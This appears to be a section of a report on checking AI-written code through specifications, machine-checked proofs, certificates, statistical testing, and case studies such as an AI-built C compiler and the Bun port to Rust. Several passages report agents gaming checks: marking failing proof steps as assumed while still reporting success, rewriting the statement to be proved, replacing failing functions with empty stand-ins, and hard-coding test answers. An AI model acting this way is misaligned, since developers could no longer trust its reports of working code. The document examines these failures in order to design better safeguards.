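Better feedback improves the specifications that agents write. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents a tool that scores preconditions and postconditions separately, then graded the finished specifications on tests the agents had not seen. With OpenAI's Codex agent, the share of tasks with an adequate postcondition rose from 60% to 75% on one set of 120 Java methods and from 25% to 41% on another. With Claude Code, the share rose from 52% to 62% on the first set, but the verifier accepted 74% of its specifications,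 down from 86%, since stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

*AUXSPEC* used test results to train models to write Lean specifications. A specification counted as acceptable if it passed the tests and satisfied AI judges. The 27-billion-parameter model wrote an acceptable one at the first attempt for 65.7% of 300 test problems, up from 4.5% before training. Claude Opus 5 did so for 57.7%. Experts then examined 100 accepted specifications from the trained models and confirmed 90. All the errors they found were in the preconditions, the part that Nair and colleagues had shown tests of outputs can miss.

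### Running the specification or asking a model to judge it

Running a specification on test cases exposes errors that a language model misses when it only reads the specification. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that had already failed a test, and it approved 49 of them (25.7%). In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), an AI judge accepted seven wrong specifications, and tests on randomly generated inputs caught two of them. The judge in *VerusEval* was also lenient, giving accepted contracts an average score of 0.93 out of 1 when it saw each one beside its code, although Verus could prove fewer than half of the contracts equivalent to their references.

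A failed test also gives people one input and one output to inspect, so they can decide whether the specification or the test is wrong. A judge gives an opinion that someone must then evaluate, and a model judging its own work may repeat the misreading that caused the error.

Tests have this advantage only where someone can supply trustworthy right and wrong answers, and only for the cases they include. In the *VerusEval* study, 4,749 contracts passed every available test, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of them equivalent to their references. In one task, Wang and colleagues deleted the requirement that a number N be greater than zero, and the weakened contract still passed every test because each invalid input also broke another rule. They recommend invalid inputs that each break a different rule. Judges remain useful for questions that tests cannot settle, such as whether a postcondition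 describes correct outputs or merely repeats an algorithm.

Reference specifications, which researchers treat as correct, need checking too. One that Nair and colleagues examined was meant to define the area of a triangle, but a misplaced condition left the area unconstrained whenever the base was not zero, so a triangle with base 2 and height 3 could have an area of 999. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious-looking reference contracts and found likely defects in 36. One of the 36, for a function that returns the smallest number in an array, did not require the answer to be in the array. All 11 accepted contracts that AI systems had written for that task included this requirement. When the researchers added it to the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to the revised version.

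## Proving correctness by machine

A team that has checked its specification can ask the AI system for a proof as well as a program. If the proof checker accepts the proof, the team relies only on the specification and the trusted base, however complicated the AI system is and even if it guessed. This can greatly reduce how much people have to read. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) contrasts 5,000 lines of generated code with a 25-line specification, though these figures are illustrative and were not measured on a project.

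### From specification to checked proof

For Fung's sorting program, the work has four steps:

1. People write the specification and check it.
2. The AI system writes the three-line program.
3. The AI system writes the proof. A proof about a loop usually needs an invariant, a fact that is still true after every pass. For Fung's program, the invariant is the fact described earlier about the first i numbers and the position of the largest one. The proof must show that it is true after the first pass and that each later pass preserves it.
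4. The proof checker goes through the proof and rejects it if any step does not follow.

A rejected proof does not show that the program is wrong, since the AI system may only have left out a step. The system can read the error message and try again, and it may change the program to make the proof easier.

Lean's kernel, a few thousand lines of code, checks a complete proof, whereas Verus turns each claim into queries for z3, a large solver that searches for a case in which the claim fails. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that no such case exists, Verus accepts the program. This leaves the AI system fewer routine steps to write out, but it adds z3 to the trusted base. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, notes that z3 has had dozens of bugs that could make it return wrong results.

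In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura argues for a kernel small enough for people to audit completely, with everything else outside the trusted base. He created Lean, so he is arguing for his own design, but he also knows the alternative well because, according to a Lean presentation (2026), he created z3 too.

Even with a small kernel, the trusted base includes other components. Lean's elaborator, for example, translates what people write into the kernel's more basic language. The Ethereum Foundation points out that a bug in the elaborator could lead the kernel to check a valid proof of the wrong statement, though it could not make a false statement provable.

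Nobody has to read the proof, which is often much longer than the program. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) had agents write software with proofs, and the strongest agent's median project had 65 lines of code and about 1,080 lines of proof. The proof also may not follow a human line of thought. *SeVerus* (2026) removed the intermediate results from existing proofs of Rust programs and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to prove the programs again. The model's successful proofs rarely recreated the missing results and usually divided the problem differently.

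Proof languages also let programmers mark a step as assumed, which is useful in unfinished work but lets an agent fake a proof. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that marked failing steps as assumed and still reported success. *Vero* copies only the agent's permitted edits into a fresh project and rejects any proof that relies on unapproved assumptions. Of the specifications that the strongest agent tested failed to prove, 14% failed because the grader rejected the attempt as cheating. So a team should run the checker itself, on its own copy of the specification, and list every assumption the proof uses.

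Even when a verifier legitimately accepts a program, it may have checked very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny. On 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked things like whether they would finish, but not whether their answers were right. The method did not require postconditions. The mistake was to report the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness.

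### Evidence for each answer

Proving a whole program correct can take a lot of work. An easier way to get a guarantee is to use a certifying algorithm, which returns evidence, called a certificate, with each answer. A small separate program checks the certificate, so the user needs to trust only that checker, not the algorithm.

A certifying version of the sorting program could return the sorted numbers along with each number's original position in the input. For the input 3, 1, 2, it would return 1, 2, 3 and the positions 2, 3, 1. The checker confirms that the output is in ascending order, that each input position appears exactly once, and that the input number at each position matches the corresponding output number. If all three checks pass, this answer is correct, even if the sorting program is a neural network that nobody can read.

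Certificates are most valuable for answers such as "no solution exists", because the user has nothing to look at. Suppose a system has two settings, x and y, and an attack works only if all four of these conditions are true:

1. x is on or y is on.
2. x is on or y is off.
3. x is off or y is on.
4. x is off or y is off.

Suppose a solver reports that the attack is impossible. Its certificate could have two steps. First, x must be on, because if x were off, condition 1 would require y to be on and condition 2 would require y to be off. Second, if x is on, condition 3 requires y to be on, which violates condition 4. The certificate lists the conditions to use at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. The checker can therefore be simple enough for someone to prove it correct, however large and complex the solver is.

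Philipp had AI agents write verified checkers of this kind for several solvers, and used the checkers on the answers to all 3,726 questions that Verus sent to z3 while verifying 20 Rust packages. Every answer passed. The project also found bugs in three existing certificate checkers and in four solvers, including z3. The solver bugs caused reports of "no solution" when one existed.

Each certificate covers only one answer. On the next input, the program may still crash or return a certificate that the checker rejects, leaving the user without a verified answer. The certificate must also apply to the problem the program was given. A fifth solver that Philipp tested produced valid proofs about a different problem.

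### Proving a rewrite equivalent

Translation validation saves work in the same way when programs are rewritten. It began with compilers, which turn readable code into fast machine instructions. Engineers can prove a compiler correct for every program it translates, as they did for much of the CompCert compiler, or they can check after each run that the output behaves like the input. The tool Alive2 does the second for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components. Alive2 follows loops for only a limited number of rounds, so it can miss a difference that appears later.

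Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, extended the idea to rewrites by AI agents. In one of their examples, a program finds the length of the longest ascending sequence that one can pick out of a list without changing the order. For 3, 1, 2 the answer is 2, from the numbers 1 and 2. The original program considers taking or skipping each number, so its work can double with every number added. The agent's version goes through the list from the end, and records for each number the length of the longest ascending sequence that starts there: 1 for the number 2, 2 for the number 1, and 1 for the number 3. The largest entry is the answer. Lean then checked the agent's proof of this statement:

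```
for every list L:  fast(L) = slow(L)
```

The slow program served as the specification, so nobody had to write a separate one. The agent could see the lists that would be used to measure speed, but it could not cheat by storing the answers, because the proof covers all lists. Tests do not give this protection. Ye, Ghai and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the graphics-chip programs that a test-based optimisation system had accepted.

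An agent can even use a method that works only on some inputs. If it has a fast routine for lists of up to ten numbers, the new program can check the length first and hand longer lists to the original. The agent then only has to prove that the routine and the original agree on short lists.

Agents produced faster versions of 156 of 189 small programs, with proofs that they were equivalent to the originals. The median gain was only about 12%, although a few programs became thousands of times faster. Agents also translated 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean and then sped up parts of them. The Lean applications became faster in 47 of 51 typical uses, by about 12% on average. The proofs do not cover the original applications, because the translations into Lean were checked only by tests. A faster version that is proved equivalent also keeps any mistakes in the program it replaces.

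### How often AI systems succeed

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, the largest test so far of whether language models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. They called this "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding. The benchmark had 12,504 specifications, and the experiments used the 10,868 that passed quality checks. Models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny.

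The Dafny figure counts a task as solved if any of the models solved it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 67.5% of the tasks, according to Wizwand's *Dafny Code Synthesis on Dafny Benchmark Overall Vericoding (aggregate)*. The tasks also differed between the three languages, since well over half of the Lean tasks came from a collection that the other two did not use. *AlgoVeri* made a fairer comparison in early 2026 by setting the same 77 classical algorithms in each language. The languages ranked in the same order, with best results of 7.8% in Lean, 24.7% in Verus and 40.3% in Dafny.

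These numbers are now out of date, at least for short programs in Lean. In October 2026, Yao, Holzer and colleagues reported in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* that their system had proved every task in CLEVER and VERINA, which together contain 350 tasks, and up to 93.5% of the *AlgoVeri* tasks. The system was given finished programs and only had to prove them correct, so the last figure isn't directly comparable with 7.8%. But writing the program as well may add little difficulty at this scale. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Claude Code wrote and verified programs for 98.1% of the CLEVER tasks whose entries were consistent.

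Success rates were much lower on harder problems in Rust. *VeriContest* (May 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competition programming problems. The strongest model wrote correct code for 97.5% of them, but produced an acceptable proof for only 13.8%, and a specification, program and proof together for 6.8%. Vempaty and colleagues later reached 7.8% on one part of the collection.

Whole projects are also difficult because a proof about one function often relies on facts about others. The 43 projects in *Vero* have several modules each, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, wrote the code and proved every specification for 27 of them. It proved 87% of the individual specifications, but the rest tended to depend on the same few missing facts, and an agent could not finish a project without finding them. Yao and colleagues' system completed 26 of the projects when it only had to write the proofs.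 De Moura wrote in early 2026 that the barrier to verified software was no longer AI capability but the quality of the proof tools. The *Vero* results from August suggest that capability still limited agents on larger projects, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) attached specifications and proofs to 500 real software repair tasks. It concluded from its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that when agents must also work out what to prove, writing the specification is the key unsolved challenge.

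### The lean-zip library

The compression library lean-zip shows what a machine-written proof achieves in a realistic program. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, asked Claude to convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean. De Moura describes four steps. Claude first wrote a readable version, including DEFLATE, the compression method at zlib's core. That version passed the existing library's tests. Claude then stated and proved theorems about it. The fourth step, still under way when de Moura wrote, was to develop a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one.

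The main theorem concerns a round trip. In simplified form, it is:

```
for all data smaller than 1 GiB, at every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

The limit of 1 GiB, about 1.07 billion bytes, exists because Claude's proof needed a bound on the number of steps, and Claude chose one large enough to finish the proof. The limit is unrelated to compression, and De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

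The theorem guarantees that compressing data below that size and then decompressing it with the same library returns the original data. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so it does not establish that files get smaller or that other software can read them. It also does not cover damaged files or files compressed by another program. The tests in the second step provide evidence about compatibility, and lean-zip has further theorems about parts of the format, but this theorem is easy to mistake for a guarantee that the whole library works.

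*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post by the blogger kirancodes, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. He removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the C library, so that the AI agent testing the library would not learn that the code came with proofs and give up early. The agent, also Claude, relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it failed. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times, while other tools checked for memory misuse. The agent also wrote 48 test files itself, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

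The agent found no memory fault in the code that the proofs covered, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. In extreme cases the runtime reserved far too little memory for an array and then wrote past the end. This affected every version of Lean up to that time. Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives, and the agent found that a 156-byte file could crash it. The file gave an enormous size for its contents, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file.

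Kirancodes concludes that verification works where people apply it. He compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, which found errors in the unproved front end but none in the proved optimisation stages. For lean-zip, though, the theorems probably deserve less credit than this comparison suggests. Lean's design prevents most memory faults even in programs without theorems, and the unproved archive parser had no memory fault of its own. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and misuse of memory, while the round-trip theorem is about getting the right data back. So the experiment gives good evidence that the library is robust, but it did little to test the theorem itself.

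### Flaws in proof checkers

The kernel of a proof checker is also software, and in 2026 people using AI systems found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a false statement. Such a flaw is serious because anyone who can prove one contradiction can prove anything.

The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a claimed disproof written with the help of AI. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reported that the proof was wrong. It depended on the kernel lacking a check. The Lean developers received a report of the flaw on 28 July and had a fix ready an hour later, according to extracts from their account that skybrian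 posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated flaw, and the false proof exploited both flaws. Nanoda's flaw had been public for about a week, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of Nanoda's flaw.

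Lean's September release notes (2026) list three more flaws, two in the kernel and one in the runtime, that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Nanoda had also accepted a false proof based on one of them. The security firm Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different problem, in which the compiled version of a text-handling function gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic. A proof can run compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel work through the definition, but the proof then relies on the compiler too. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, including this one. Machine Logic notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had flaws that let false proofs through.

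According to Lean's release notes, the three flaws from September require deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. This is more reassuring for a mathematician who writes their own proofs than for a team that gets them from an AI agent, because developers often train or instruct agents to satisfy the checker by whatever means work. Yao and colleagues saw coding agents add assumptions and rewrite the statement they were supposed to prove. De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true only if the checker is correct and the statement cannot be changed.

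The usual safeguard against a faulty checker is to run several independent ones. Besides its official C++ kernel, Lean has nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Each can check the same proof, and a disagreement reveals a fault in at least one of them. A false proof goes undetected only if every checker wrongly accepts it. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million.

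Different checkers can still share mistakes, though. Part of lean4lean is a translation of the official kernel and inherited the flaw behind the Collatz case. An agent searching for weaknesses can also target two checkers at once, so its false proofs are not a random sample. Independent checkers still make deception much harder, particularly if different people wrote them from different designs and the team keeps them up to date. But they all check the same theorem, so adding more cannot reveal that the specification is wrong.

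### What proofs usually leave out

Most specifications describe which output a program must return but not how long it may take. Fung's program meets the specification for sorting, but on a list of a million records it would make a trillion comparisons. Agents can take advantage of such gaps without doing anything wrong. In five cases in *Vero*, an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original algorithms. A team that needs speed has to measure it or put it in the specification.

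Timing can also leak secrets. De Moura gives the example of an AI system that rewrites software for encrypting internet traffic. The new version returns the right outputs, but one of its decisions depends on the secret key, so an attacker who measures how long the code takes to run could learn something about the key. Proving that the old and new versions return the same outputs doesn't rule out this leak, but a proof can do so if the specification forbids decisions that depend on the key.

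Proofs also tend to treat memory as unlimited, although real machines run out of it, as the crash in lean-zip's archive parser showed. They rarely cover the files, networks, clocks and other programs that the code interacts with. Ye, Ghai and colleagues left such interactions out of their study because Lean's logic does not define how they behave. *SWE-Proof* handled them by stating assumptions about the environment as axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. If engineers wrongly assume that a database never returns the same employee twice, a payroll program proved correct under that assumption can still pay someone twice.

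Philipp found a gap of this kind in one of his own verified checkers. A deliberately altered version, with two of the commands that end the program swapped, printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. Verus still accepted this version, because the proof covered the checking but not the code that printed the result. Philipp extended the proof to cover that code. He also requires every component to come with a list of what remains unproved, such as the code that reads input files, and a reason for trusting each item. His agents test the file-reading code by comparing independent versions of it and by planting errors to see whether the tests detect them.

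## Testing, and how much confidence tests give

Most machine-written programs come without a proof, and a proved program usually has parts that the proof does not cover, such as lean-zip's archive parser. Teams have to rely largely on tests for all of this code. One passed test shows only that the program was right once, but a long run of passed tests can also give an upper limit on how often the program is likely to fail, provided the inputs are a fair sample of real use.

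### What a clean run implies

Suppose a payroll program fails on a fraction p of the requests it receives, and the team draws n real requests at random as tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean run, the team can ask which p would give a clean run only one time in twenty:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
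n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
p is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small
```

If a program passes n tests without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that a program with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than one time in twenty.

A program that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail on up to 3 in 10,000 requests. If it handles a million requests a day, that is up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot distinguish zero from 300. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure. If one of the 10,000 tests fails and the team leaves the program unchanged, the limit rises to about 4.7 in 10,000. If the team fixes the fault, it has a new program and should, strictly speaking, start counting tests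 again from zero.

### Very low failure rates

Running three million automated tests of a payroll program may be practical, but a flight controller would need far more testing because aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, it would have to run for three billion hours without failing, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running side by side.

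Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method avoids the infeasible amount of testing needed to measure very low failure rates. One proposed solution was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output most versions agreed on. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring such a low rate of joint failure would take as much testing as measuring an equally low failure rate in a single program.

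In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for a time t without failing, a person with no prior opinion of it should put the chance that it runs for a further time s without failing at t/(t + s). A program that has run for ten years without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running for ten more, and it would need 990 such years for a 99% chance. People seldom start with no opinion, since they usually have other evidence, such as good engineering practice. But Littlewood and Strigini found that this evidence also fell far short of supporting claims of ultrahigh dependability, even when combined with tests.

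### When the program has been fitted to its tests

The 3/n bound depends on four assumptions. The test inputs must occur in the same proportions as in real use, so a payroll team that tests only domestic employees learns nothing about how the program handles people who work abroad. The tests must be independent, since ten thousand near-copies of one payslip provide little more evidence than a single test. A person or another program must notice every wrong answer. The program must not have been written or changed to fit the particular tests it passed, an assumption that AI-written code often violates.

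An agent that can read the tests could, in the extreme case, write code that only stores the expected answers. For example, a program that looks up its output in a table of 10,000 lists and their sorted versions would pass 10,000 sorting tests but fail on any list outside the table. If the test suite is public, the model's training data may also have included it.

Fitting can happen without any such trick. Suppose an agent writes twenty programs, each of which fails on 3 requests in 10,000, though not on the same ones. It keeps the first program that passes a fixed set of 10,000 tests. Each program has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The team sees a clean run, which would be surprising from a single faulty program but is more likely than not when the agent tries twenty. An agent that patches each failing case until none remains can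 have the same effect with fewer attempts.

An agent's own tests have a further weakness. If the agent misreads a request such as "remove duplicates", it will probably make the same mistake in both the program and the tests, so the program will pass. As de Moura observes, testing finds nothing when the tests and the code share wrong assumptions.

### Anthropic's C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, Nicholas Carlini describes a C compiler that AI agents wrote almost without supervision. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks and produced 100,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. He reasoned that the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined, so flawed tests would lead them to solve the wrong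 problem.

The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used, including a notoriously hard one from GCC, the standard open-source compiler. It also built a working Linux kernel for three families of processor. Carlini reports that it cannot compile every project, and that the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are all turned off. It calls GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini warns against assuming the work is finished when all the tests pass, because in his experience it seldom is.

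De Moura goes further, claiming that the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite and so will not generalise. His essay, which argues for proof over testing, gives no examples. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM and Clang compiler projects, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Simon Willison's note on *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Both could be right, since well-organised code can still contain shortcuts that help only with the tests.

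The list of large programs that the compiler can build does not settle how well it handles unfamiliar code, because its success is partly the result of developing it on several of those same programs. After the test suites reached 99%, Carlini had each agent work on a different project, such as SQLite, Redis or Lua, and later on the Linux kernel. The share of unfamiliar C projects that the compiler handles correctly would be better evidence, but Carlini reports only that it builds many, not all.

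### Keeping some tests hidden

A team can get that kind of evidence by setting some tests aside before the work starts, where the agent cannot read them. The agent uses the visible tests to find its mistakes, and the team runs the hidden ones when the agent has finished. If the program passes 99% of the visible tests but only 80% of comparable hidden ones, much of the visible score came from fitting the program to the visible tests. If the team drew the hidden tests at random from real requests and the program passes them all, the 3/n bound applies.

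Hidden tests become less useful each time the team tells the agent which one failed, because the agent can then fit the program to that test too. After a few rounds, the team needs new ones. The expected answers should also come from a person or an older program, not from the model that wrote the code. The drawback of hiding tests is that the agent can't learn from failures it doesn't see. Hiding them is worth the trouble when a program will run for years or when nobody intends to read the code, but not for a throwaway script.

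### Ways to generate more tests

A person who writes tests one at a time has to think of each input and work out the correct output. Four methods reduce this work, and they suit different programs.

Property-based testing replaces the expected answers with a rule that every output must satisfy. For sorting, a tool generates thousands of random lists, runs the program on each, and checks that the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. When an input fails, the tool looks for a smaller one that also fails. For the bad edit to Fung's program that starts the inner loop after position i, the tool might first find a failing list of forty numbers and then reduce it to 0, 1, which the edited program turns into 1, 0. De Moura thinks this method would probably have caught the hard-coding he describes, because stored answers don't help when the inputs change on every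 run.

Engineers need to design the generator with some care. Suppose a program wrongly drops repeated numbers, and the tool makes lists of ten numbers between one and a million. Only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, so 10,000 random lists would probably all pass. Drawing the numbers from 1 to 20 exposes the fault almost at once. Property-based tests take little effort when the specification is short, and a team that has already written a specification can often reuse it.

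O'Brien and colleagues note that scientists often simulate systems they cannot observe directly, so they do not know in advance what a correct result looks like. Metamorphic testing can find errors when nobody knows the right answer, by checking whether a program's answers to related questions are consistent. If the program that plans a delivery van's route gives 41 km for twelve addresses and 39 km after someone adds a thirteenth, its first answer was not the shortest, because the van could have driven the 39 km route and skipped the extra stop. But a program that always chose the longest possible route would pass this test, since that route also gets no shorter when someone adds a stop. The method is most useful for simulations, forecasts and searches for a best plan, where the alternative is often just to judge whether the output seems reasonable.

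If an older program does the same job, the team can run both on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Carlini used GCC this way when his agents got stuck compiling the Linux kernel. All 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. He wrote a test that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the problem was among the files the new compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down by moving some of those back to GCC. This let different agents work on different bugs. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

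Comparing a rewrite's output with the old program's is usually the most efficient way to test it, because engineers only have to run the old program to get every expected answer. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both programs make. It also flags harmless differences, which somebody has to sort from real faults.

Fuzzing, which found the crash in lean-zip's archive parser, often starts with valid files. The fuzzer alters them at random and keeps each altered file that makes the program run a new part of its code. For example, changing one length field in a payroll file might make the program read past the end of its memory. Fuzzing needs mostly computer time, so it is worth running continuously on anything that reads files or messages from strangers. However, a fuzzer normally detects only crashes, hangs and misuse of memory, so it would miss a bug that makes a payroll program pay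 everyone double. The 3/n bound does not apply to fuzzing, even after billions of runs, because real users do not send such inputs in the same proportions.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing, one of the constraints that Martin places on his agents, measures the quality of tests by the share of planted errors they detect. Suppose the tests for Fung's program check only that the output is in ascending order and has the right length. A mutation tool might replace the swap with a copy, so that the value of a[j] overwrites a[i]. The altered program turns 3, 1, 2 into 3, 3, 3, and the tests pass. The team learns from the undetected error that no test checks whether the output contains the same numbers as the input.

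Some undetected changes are harmless. If the tool changes "<" to "<=", the program also swaps equal numbers, which makes no difference to the result. A team should therefore not expect its tests to catch every planted error, and somebody has to look at the ones they miss. The method is also slow. Running a ten-minute test suite once for each of a thousand planted errors takes almost a week, unless the team runs many copies at once or runs only the relevant tests.

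The expense is easiest to justify for small, important components when engineers will rely on the tests to decide whether to use code they have not read. A high detection rate still does not show that the tests check for what people wanted.

### The Bun port

The port of Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, is probably the largest public trial of relying on tests to accept AI-written code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Bun had crashes and memory leaks, so Sumner wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed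 about a year.

The conditions were unusually good for testing. The test suite already existed and was written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on the old and the new Bun. On one version of Linux, it contained 60,624 tests, which made 1,386,826 individual checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. He also asked the agents for a close, file-by-file translation, which left them less room to write a program that merely passed the tests.

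Even so, the agents could see the tests and worked until the tests passed. Earlier, when the goal was only to get the code to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins until Sumner changed the instructions. In the first full run of the suite, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 failed, and on 14 May everything passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. At least one of the failures came from an improvement. The test passed only if Bun failed to read a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version used less memory and could read it.

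Passing the suite showed that the port behaved as expected in more than 60,000 situations that Bun's developers had thought worth testing. The result doesn't establish a failure rate, because the developers chose the tests to cover Bun's features rather than sampling them from real use, and the agents had spent days trying to make the port pass them. The formula's limit for 60,624 tests, about one failure in 20,000 uses, therefore doesn't apply.

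By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every build, but Rust omits the equivalent check from release builds, along with any code inside it. The missing instruction broke live updating of web pages in some projects.

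Another fault arose because an agent had left a temporary value in place of a calculation. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit. The lower limit also exposed an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. In a third case, Bun displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

Although the test suite passed, Sumner kept the merged code in a preview version while further security reviews took place and fuzzers ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Anthropic's Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed". Prisma, a company that makes database tools, ran the same script repeatedly on the old and new versions. The old one leaked memory until it passed 900 MiB at around the 96th repetition, while the new one stayed below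 about 118 MiB through all 4,096.

The stable release followed on 20 August, three months after the suite first passed. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), reports that Bun now passed 1,517 more of the tests belonging to Node.js, the program it aims to replace. The first patch, version 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues, and its release notes label at least 13 of them as regressions in 1.4.0, meaning things that had worked before. Some network requests timed out early, some downloads were cut short, and some hostnames on private networks no longer resolved. The notes do not identify which of these came from the translation. Version 1.4 also included new features and rewritten networking modules, so the regressions cannot all be attributed to the translation.

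The same caution applies to *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a log from the Japanese blog エンジニアノート. It records four things that broke in a move from Bun 1.3 to 1.4, including a missing function and a settings file that Bun now read more strictly. Some of the breakage was probably deliberate, since the log refers readers to an official list of incompatible changes. The log's author had few automated tests and mostly checked the move by starting the programs and sending them requests.

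In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz advises anyone copying the method to have an engineer who knows the code very well and tests so thorough that passing them means the program works. The advice is sound, but the 19 faults show that even Bun's suite did not meet that standard. Ordinary maintenance also introduced new faults, including an error in the first patch that affected how Bun renames variables when it packages a program. In most reported cases the packaged program failed to start, but according to Bun's notes on version 1.4.2, the error could also produce code that ran and computed wrong values. The developers fixed it and added a test.

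## Simplifying the solution without changing what it does

Tests and proofs can justify running a payroll program that nobody understands, but someone will still have to change it when the payroll rules change. Refactoring, which means rewriting a program without changing its behaviour, can make it simpler and leave that person less to learn. AI systems can do most of the refactoring, but the result is a new program, and the team can rely on it only as far as they have checked that it still behaves the same way.

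### One change at a time

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the behaviour that must not change, with tests or a formal specification.
2. Make one small change.
3. Run the tests again. If the old version had a proof, the new one needs its own, or a proof that the two are equivalent.
4. Keep the change if the check succeeds and the program is simpler. Otherwise go back to the previous version.

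If a check fails after a small change, the team knows what caused it. Suppose an AI system wrote this function to find the average pay in a department:

```
function average_pay(staff)
    total = 0
    count = 0
    highest = 0
    for each person in staff
        if person.pay > highest then highest = person.pay
        total = total + person.pay
        count = count + 1
    if count = 0 then return 0
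    return total / count
```

The result does not depend on "highest", so both lines that mention it can be deleted. The loop adds one to "count" for each person, so the length of the list can replace "count". A built-in sum can then replace what remains of the loop. The tests pass after each change.

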